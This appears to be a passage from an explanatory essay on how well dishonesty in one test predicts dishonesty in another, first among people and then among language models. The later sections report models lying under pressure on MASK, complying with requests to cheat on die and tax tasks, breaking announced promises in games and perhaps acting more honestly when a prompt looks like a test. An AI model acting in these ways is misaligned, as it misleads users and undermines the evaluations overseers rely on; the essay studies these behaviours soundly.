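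The same passengers also played a game in which they decided whether to buy a €1.70 ticket for each of seven imaginary bus journeys, knowing that no inspector would check. People who had arrived without a real ticket skipped 45 per cent of the imaginary ones, compared with 28 per cent for ticket holders. The implied correlation is 0.23, close to that for the die task, even though the game imitated fare-dodging directly.

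Dai and colleagues also asked how often people travelled without a ticket. Those who admitted doing so at least once in ten trips skipped 50 per cent of the tickets in the game, compared with 18 per cent for everyone else, which implies a correlation of 0.43. In the die task, the two groups reported red about equally often, but those who admitted dodging fares were less likely to report blue.

Thirty-three people who had no ticket but said they never travelled without one help to explain the difference. On the die, 64 per cent of them reported red, just like the people without tickets who admitted dodging fares. In the bus game, they skipped only 23 per cent of the tickets. Dai and colleagues suggest that these people care about their image, and were more honest in the game because the experimenter could see their choices. They resemble David in the earlier example, who lies freely only when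 nobody can know. But people answered the question about fares after playing the game, so some may have matched their answers to what they had just done.

Thirty-five other participants had come straight from paying a fine for travelling without a ticket. They reported red only 43 per cent of the time, but skipped 42 per cent of the tickets in the bus game. Paying the fine may have made them temporarily more honest about the die, or people who pay their fines may be more honest than other fare-dodgers. The low share of reds could also be due to chance, because the group was so small.

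### Keeping an overpayment

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues gave the same die task to students and then put €5 too much in their pay envelopes. The correct amount stayed on each student's screen, and the researchers reminded everyone to check the money. Of the 180 students they overpaid, 147 kept the extra €5. Those students reported red 71 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the 33 who gave it back. These figures imply a correlation of 0.25 between keeping the money and reporting red.

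Potters and Stoop (2016), in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, found a similar link using a mind game in which unusually high earnings suggested cheating. They paid participants by bank transfer and deliberately overpaid some of them. They then emailed all participants, stating their earnings and asking whether the money had arrived. Cheating in the game correlated at 0.31 with failing to report the overpayment.

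Both experiments count anyone who failed to notice the extra money as dishonest. If carelessness is unrelated to cheating, these errors weaken the measured correlation, and the true one may be stronger. Keeping an overpayment is also a more passive kind of dishonesty than misreporting a die roll, because it doesn't necessarily involve telling a lie.

### Claiming too much pay

Albertazzi (2021), in *Individual cheating in the lab*, chose an act outside the laboratory that did require a lie. The experiment began with a new task that identifies individual liars. Participants at the University of Essex saw 60 colour names for five seconds and silently chose one. They then saw three short lists of colours, worth £1, £3 and £5, and could claim the money if their colour was in one of them. None of the listed colours had been among the original 60, so every claim was false. Of the 249 participants,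 59 per cent claimed money, and few seem to have guessed that the lists were designed to catch liars.

A few days later, participants reported their total earnings on a form and received whatever they claimed. A hidden code on the form let Albertazzi compare the claim with the true amount. One group left their forms in lockers and collected the cash without meeting anyone. Just under 19 per cent of that group claimed too much, compared with 5 per cent of those who handed the form to the experimenter.

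Lying about the colours barely predicted claiming too much pay. The correlation (phi) was 0.04 among the 123 people who used lockers and 0.08 among the 103 who met the experimenter. The second correlation is almost uninformative because only about five people in that group over-claimed. In the locker group, 66 per cent had lied about the colours, and the difference between the cheating rates on the two tasks would alone limit phi to about 0.35. The margin of error around 0.04 extends to about 0.22, so a moderate link is still possible.

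The locker result is nevertheless a problem for the threshold account. Far fewer people over-claimed their pay than lied in the colour game, so on that account everyone who over-claimed should also have lied about the colours. But honest players and liars over-claimed at similar rates, so roughly a third of the over-claimers had been honest in the game. Luck can't explain this, because Albertazzi knew on both occasions who had lied.

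Albertazzi found that earnings in the laboratory didn't predict over-claiming, which is evidence against the explanation that people who lied about the colours felt they had already earned enough. Another possible explanation is that writing a false sum on a pay form feels like stealing, while lying about a colour feels like part of a game.

Participants had also played an ordinary mind game with a five-coloured die, in which 60 per cent claimed a match instead of the 20 per cent expected by chance. In the locker group, those claims correlated at 0.16 with over-claiming pay. Albertazzi contrasts this with the correlation of 0.04 for the colour game, but with 123 people the difference could easily be chance.

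The two laboratory games were also only weakly related. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.15 between lying about the colours and claiming a match, or 0.19 after correcting for luck in the mind game. In both games people could profit by misreporting a private thought, and they played both in the same session. Thielmann and colleagues' findings would lead us to expect a much stronger correlation between such structurally similar tasks. If the games hardly predict each other, it isn't surprising that they hardly predict what people do with a pay form.

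### Misconduct at school and work

Dai and colleagues describe two studies that link cheating in experiments to breaking rules more generally. In a 2018 study by Cohn and Maréchal, cheating in a coin-flip task predicted misbehaviour among middle-school and high-school pupils. In a study by Hanna and Wang, nurses in India who reported better die rolls were more likely to be absent from work.

Dai and colleagues point out that school misbehaviour isn't the same as dishonesty. A pupil can disrupt a lesson without deceiving anybody. Albertazzi puts both studies in the broader category of rule violation. As with Gross and De Dreu's bucket task, the link could come from a general disregard for rules. That would affect behaviour in coin-flip tasks and classrooms but need not make someone more likely to deceive a friend.

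### Offences that people say they would commit

In *What Deters Crime?*, Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2016) had 1,100 people in five countries play a game with a virtual die, then asked how likely they would be to commit seven minor crimes, such as evading tax, speeding, bribing a police officer and forging a doctor's signature. Before each of 20 rolls, players silently chose the top or bottom of the die. After the roll, they reported their choice and earned ten cents for each dot on the side they reported. Honest players would name the higher-paying side half the time. Country averages ranged from 56 per cent in Portugal to 60 per cent in the United States.

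The overall correlation between naming the better side and expecting to commit crimes was 0.08, and luck in the rolls explains little of why it was so weak. If about one person in six always lied, 20 rolls would measure lying fairly reliably, and correcting for luck would raise the correlation only to 0.09. If 60 per cent of people lied on a quarter of their bad choices, the corrected correlation would be about 0.16.

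Mann and colleagues found that the correlation between lying in the die game and saying in a survey that one would break the law was 0.26 in the United States and 0.20 in Germany, and was not statistically significant in China, Colombia or Portugal. In both the United States and Germany, the correlation came from the students. The students were tested in university rooms and other people in coffee shops, so the setting may matter as well as age or education. A more basic problem is that someone who lies about the die may also lie about being willing to evade tax, and would look dishonest in the game but law-abiding in the survey.

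Garcia-Rada and colleagues' related survey covered eight areas of life and found that a person's answers were more alike within an area than between areas. The published reliabilities suggest that the difference was modest, with two acts correlating at about 0.27 on average if they were in the same area and at 0.17 to 0.20 if they were in different areas. If so, a person's average for one area, such as work, would correlate at about 0.5 with their average for another, such as friendship.

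That is a lot of overlap for a survey whose main finding is that dishonesty depends on the area of life, and Garcia-Rada and colleagues don't rule out a common moral factor. But some of the overlap may come from how people answer surveys. A person who avoids high numbers on any scale, or hates to admit to anything, will look honest in all eight areas. Garcia-Rada and colleagues acknowledge that such habits make honesty look more general than it is.

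### Does resemblance explain which links hold?

If people are consistent only between similar situations, laboratory cheating should best predict the conduct that most resembles it. The table compares the main results before any correction for luck.

| Study and task | Conduct outside the task | What the dishonest person does | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, die roll | Travelling without a ticket | Doesn't pay | 0.18 |
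| Dai and colleagues, bus game | Travelling without a ticket | Doesn't pay | 0.23 |
| Dai and colleagues, die roll (students) | Keeping an overpayment | Says nothing | 0.25 |
| Potters and Stoop, mind game | Keeping an overpayment | Says nothing | 0.31 |
| Albertazzi, colour game (lockers) | Claiming too much pay | Writes a false number | 0.04 |
| Albertazzi, mind game (lockers) | Claiming too much pay | Writes a false number | 0.16 |
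| Mann and colleagues, 20 die rolls | Minor crimes, by the person's own forecast | Varies with the crime | 0.08 |

Albertazzi's pay form is the closest match to a standard cheating task. In both, a person makes a false report to get money from the researchers, and the lie seems untraceable. Yet the colour game predicted over-claiming on the form worse than a die roll predicted fare-dodging, even though fare-dodging has a different victim, involves no false statement and carries the risk of a fine. The bus game copied the real situation but predicted who had a real ticket little better than the die roll did.

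Some evidence suggests that whether people cheat is more consistent across similar situations. Dai and colleagues describe List's study of sellers in open-air markets, some of whom broke agreements with one another. Cheating in the market correlated with cheating in an experiment that kept the market setting, but hardly at all with cheating in an abstract laboratory game. This result is based on 17 dishonest sellers. In a survey by Garcia-Rada and colleagues, dishonest acts in the same area of life were also associated somewhat more strongly than acts in different areas.

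The number of people who misbehave may matter as much. In Lyon, 42 per cent of passengers had no ticket, and 82 per cent of the overpaid students kept the money. Only 19 per cent of Albertazzi's locker group claimed too much. When few people misbehave, unequal cheating rates limit how strong the correlation can be, and a few unusual cases can obscure it. But most of these samples are small, and the margins of error around the correlations of 0.04 and 0.18 overlap, so the order of the correlations in the table could be partly due to chance. It is too early to say which features of everyday temptations make laboratory cheating a better predictor of how people respond to them.

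## Correlating language models' scores on different honesty tests

Researchers now give honesty tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If they give two tests to the same models, they can correlate the scores as psychologists do with people, counting each model as one participant.

Luck distorts models' scores much less than people's. An experimenter who shows a model a die roll knows the number, and so can tell honest winners from cheats. The experimenter can also repeat a test hundreds of times without boredom affecting the results, and earlier answers don't influence later ones unless the experimenter includes them in the prompt.

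In each of the 1,500 test cases in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the model was given a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers also asked about the same fact several times without pressure, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Among ten well-known models, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

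With 1,500 cases, chance typically moves a model's lying rate by about 1.3 percentage points, while the ten rates have a standard deviation of 11 points. The reliability is therefore about 0.99, compared with 0.23 for the single coin flip in the earlier example.

Repetition doesn't remove errors in scoring, though. Ren and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and it agreed with human judges in 86 per cent of the cases they checked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that MASK also misses some lies, because models often lie about something other than the one fact the test checks. The paper adds that differences between models will probably still show. But if the scoring misses more lies from some models than from others, it will distort their ranking however many cases they answer, much as careless addition distorts scores on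 a matrix task.

### Die rolls, taxes and broken promises

Some researchers have given models the same tasks as people. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them. Higher reports earned them more money. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time.

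The same four models also did a tax task, in which under-reporting a person's income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. They complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare no income. Human agents complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully across the two tasks, although they earned more by obeying.

These results compare average behaviour, and four models are too few for a useful correlation. Even if compliance in the two tasks correlated at 0.9, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.45 to nearly 1. The tasks also measure whether a model will cheat when a person asks it to, so a correlation between them could reflect obedience rather than honesty, as with Gross and De Dreu's bucket task.

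In other experiments, nobody asks the model to deceive. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses two-player games with a messaging stage, similar to sender-receiver games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports how often nine models broke public promises in six games. Each model was told what it had announced to the other players, then asked what it would actually do. Average rates of promise-breaking ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

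The researchers ran the games with groups of three, four and five players, so their results show whether the models kept their order when only the group size changed. The published rates for groups of three and five correlate at 0.94. Without Qwen3-30B, which broke far fewer promises than any other model, the correlation falls to 0.78, which is still high but based on only eight models.

Changing the game affected promise-breaking more than changing the group size did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 33 per cent of its promises in one game and 100 per cent in another. Its rate was not consistent in absolute terms, but the models could still have ranked in the same order in each game.

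### Three scores for knowing what one doesn't know

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) correlated several honesty scores across 14 models. It studied "epistemic honesty", or claiming no more than one has grounds to claim. A model can fail at this by guessing, without contradicting anything it believes, so the test measures something different from lying.

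They asked each model 3,000 questions that it probably couldn't answer. Some concerned people and places that don't exist, events after the model's training data ended, or very obscure facts. Others concerned a document from which the researchers had removed the relevant information. They calculated three scores:

- Restraint is the share of questions on which the model declined to answer or qualified its answer.
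- Avoidance of false answers is the share of questions on which the model didn't give an unqualified wrong answer.
- Calibration measures how closely the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did give an unqualified answer.

Restraint and avoidance of false answers correlated at 0.99, mostly because Şenol and colleagues defined them so that they differ only when a model gives a correct, unqualified answer. On half of the questions (those about invented things and missing information), no answer could count as correct, so the two scores were identical. Calibration correlated at only 0.33 with restraint and 0.42 with avoidance of false answers, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

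Şenol and colleagues also combined the three scores into one and compared it across types of question. Scores on invented things, recent events and obscure facts correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.95, but with scores on the documents at only −0.21 to 0.02. Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on the documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first and eleventh.

This resembles the findings on people, whose behaviour is more consistent across structurally similar tasks than across different ones. In the first three types of question, a model has to recognise the limits of what it learned in training, while with the documents it has to notice that a text lacks the answer. But the models differed least on the documents, which makes any link harder to detect, and the confidence intervals include moderate correlations in either direction.

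### What fourteen models can show

Asking 3,000 questions makes each model's score precise, but it doesn't make 14 models into a large sample. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For a correlation of 0.3, *z* is 0.31. With 14 models the standard error is 0.30, so the 95 per cent interval for *z* runs from −0.28 to 0.90. Converting back gives a correlation between about −0.27 and 0.72.

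With 14 models, a correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a strong link between two honesty tests, no link or a weak negative one. Asking the models a million questions would hardly change the confidence interval. A correlation has to be at least 0.53 to be statistically significant with this many models. A researcher would need about 85 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

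The formula also assumes that the models are independent, which they are not, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text and build new models from old ones. Of the 14 models, four came from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two each from Google, Meta and Amazon, and one from DeepSeek. If each of these six developers counted as only one case, the interval around 0.3 would run from −0.68 to 0.89.

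### Four models called Claude

Related models can even change the sign of a correlation. Anthropic's four Claude models had the four highest restraint scores in the study by Şenol and colleagues. The published scores give these correlations between restraint and calibration:

| Models | Number | Average restraint | Average calibration | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −0.96 |
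| All others | 10 | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| All models | 14 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Within each group, models that scored higher on restraint tended to score lower on calibration. The overall correlation is positive only because Claude models averaged higher on both, as in the earlier example of two laboratories.

The correlations within the groups are very uncertain, especially the one based on four models. The difference between Claude and the others may also be real, and it would matter to someone choosing between developers, but it is closer to one observation about Anthropic than to four about language models.

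Scoring errors account for less than a third of the 41-point gap in restraint between Claude and the other models. Two people checked a sample of 560 answers and found that the automatic scoring had understated restraint by about 12 percentage points more for the other models than for Claude.

### Bigger models and more factual models

Differences in capability can also create a correlation between models' scores on two honesty tests, or hide one. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate, meaning that their beliefs were correct more often, but also lied more. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate without being consistently more honest.

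Ren and colleagues don't give a correlation between accuracy and honesty in their main results, but the two figures limit what it can be. If two measures correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other must lie within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Given correlations of 0.87 and −0.60, the correlation between accuracy and honesty can range from about −0.91 to −0.13. The more accurate of these 27 models were therefore less honest on average, though the strength of the relationship is unclear.

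Differences in computing power can make scores on two honesty tests correlate, just as a shared personality trait can. If each test correlates at −0.60 with computing power and the tests have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.36. If capability instead lowers scores on one test and raises them on the other, it will push the correlation below zero.

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, found a different relationship when they tested 31 models in Dutch for use by the City of Amsterdam. They measured factuality by a model's performance on multiple-choice questions, and honesty by the share of 530 other prompts on which it acknowledged that it couldn't or shouldn't answer, for example because the question contained a false premise. Their published scores imply a correlation of 0.34 between the two.

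GPT-5 was the most factual model (0.76) but scored only 0.14 on honesty. GPT-4o was almost as factual (0.73) and had the highest honesty score, 0.43. Samson and colleagues write that GPT-5 was the least honest model they tested, but in their full results four smaller models scored lower, between 0.08 and 0.12. GPT-5 is an exception to a weak positive trend between factuality and honesty, so its score doesn't show that factual models are generally less honest.

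The Dutch results and MASK don't necessarily conflict. A more capable model may recognise more false premises and so do better on the Dutch test. On MASK, the same model may be better at writing the misleading press statement that the prompt calls for.

Researchers can adjust for capability by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how two tests correlate among equally capable models. If both tests correlate at −0.60 with computing power and at 0.50 with each other, the partial correlation is (0.50 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.22. The adjustment works only if the measure of capability separates the models. When Şenol and colleagues asked their models to find an answer that a document did contain, the models were right 99.2 per cent of the time. This rules out poor reading of short documents as the reason for low honesty scores, but the models' results on this check are too similar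 to show whether more general ability matters.

### Similar names and different measures

The Dutch study also tested the same models on several kinds of honesty. Its prompts covered five situations, but almost every model failed when a question needed specialist expertise. The other four situations were false premises, missing details, questions that needed up-to-date information, and requests involving images or sound. The models' published scores on these four correlate with each other at between 0.16 and 0.54, averaging about 0.35.

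That is somewhat higher than the correlations of 0.2 to 0.25 among Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren and the students in Saarland. But the same three language models judged all the answers, and a judge that is lenient towards one model's style may raise that model's scores in every category. The panel also contains related models, including the full and compressed versions of Qwen3 32B, which both scored 0.30 on honesty overall.

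Individual models could still score very differently across categories. Google's Gemma 3 12B acknowledged the problem in 68 per cent of the prompts with a false premise, but in only 2 per cent of those that needed recent information. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 49 and 62 per cent respectively. A buyer who wanted a chatbot to warn people about outdated answers would learn little from its score on the false-premise prompts.

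Language models' scores on different researchers' tests may correlate because the tests reward the same habit of not answering directly. MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, so dodging a question improves a model's honesty score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 per cent of cases, but no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46 per cent, so at least another 27 per cent of Claude's cases must have been evasions, refusals or cases in which it had no consistent belief. Declining to answer also raises a model's restraint score on Şenol and colleagues' test. A model trained to be cautious could therefore do well on both tests without being unusually truthful when it does answer.

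Other tests measure skill at deception rather than willingness to deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social game, which requires deceiving the other players. The researchers expected honest models to win less often, but the correlation was only −0.16. Gemma4-26B and Kimi-K2.5 had similar honesty scores (55 and 58) but won 37 and 67 per cent of their games as impostor. A model can be good at deception in a game and still be honest outside it.

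A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, just as people lie less when an experimenter can check. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "ABC Company" partly for this reason. If some models recognise tests more often than others and behave better when they do, those models will look more honest on every obvious test, and scores on those tests will correlate. The correlation could disappear on a test that resembles ordinary use.

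The table shows the main correlations between models. The intervals use the formula above and treat the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Study | Models | Measures | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şenol and colleagues | 14 | Restraint and avoidance of false answers | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Şenol and colleagues | 14 | Restraint and calibration | 0.33 | −0.24 to 0.73 |
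| Şenol and colleagues | 14 | Avoidance of false answers and calibration | 0.42 | −0.14 to 0.78 |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 | Computing power and honesty under pressure | −0.60 | −0.80 to −0.28 |
| Samson and colleagues | 31 | Factuality and admitting limits | 0.34 | −0.02 to 0.62 |
| *Lies We Can See* | 12 | Honesty under pressure and winning as impostor | −0.16 | −0.67 to 0.45 |

Only the rows from Şenol and colleagues compare one honesty score with another. Only one of those correlations is clearly different from zero, and it is between two scores that overlap by definition.

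### One model and many prompts

Many studies of model honesty examine how a single model's behaviour changes from prompt to prompt. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that two measures of deception rose together in most models as the questions became harder. This is a correlation within individual models, so models that score higher than others on one measure could still tend to score lower on the other.

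Suppose model A lies on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of easy, medium and hard questions in one test, and on 40, 50 and 60 per cent in another. Model B has the same rates with the tests swapped. Within each model, the lying rates on the two tests are perfectly correlated across difficulty levels, but A lies less than B on the first test and more on the second.

Comparing models with each other corresponds to asking whether the same people cheat in different tasks. The correlation within a model is more like finding that a person cheats more in both tasks when the reward goes up, which shows how the person responds to circumstances but not how they compare with other people.

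Researchers can also alter one model and see whether the change carries over to another test, which is hard to do with people. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting the internal calculations of Llama 3.3 70B to make it answer more honestly. The researchers developed the adjustments on their own scenarios and tried them on MASK, where the model's honesty score rose from 54 per cent to between 76 and 81 per cent. The gain was smaller on some kinds of question, such as those about statistics.

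In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers gave models extra training to imitate narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and the models then lied more in a deception task. Such experiments suggest that several kinds of dishonest answer share a cause inside a model. But unaltered models that do well on one honesty test may not do well on another, because developers may have trained each model to be honest in different situations.

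Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, asked whether models behave as their answers to personality questionnaires suggest. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, then tested them for risk-taking, bias, going along with a user's opinion, and two kinds of honesty. One honesty test checked whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The other checked whether the model stated the same confidence in an answer when it reviewed it.

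Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly changed its questionnaire answers but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

Questionnaires seem to predict honesty better in people than in models, since Honesty-Humility predicts who lies about dice rolls and coin flips. But Han and colleagues didn't measure that trait, and their honesty tests concerned confidence rather than lying for gain, so the comparison isn't direct. They also ran each model 27 times on each item, with different prompts and settings, and analysed models both separately and together. Their results therefore mix differences between models with variation between runs of the same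 model.

Running one model 1,000 times isn't equivalent to testing 1,000 different participants. If every run uses the same prompts and starts afresh, the runs differ only by chance, so whether the model lies on one run of a test is unrelated to whether it lies on the matching run of another test. The correlation across runs will therefore be about zero, however honest or dishonest the model is.
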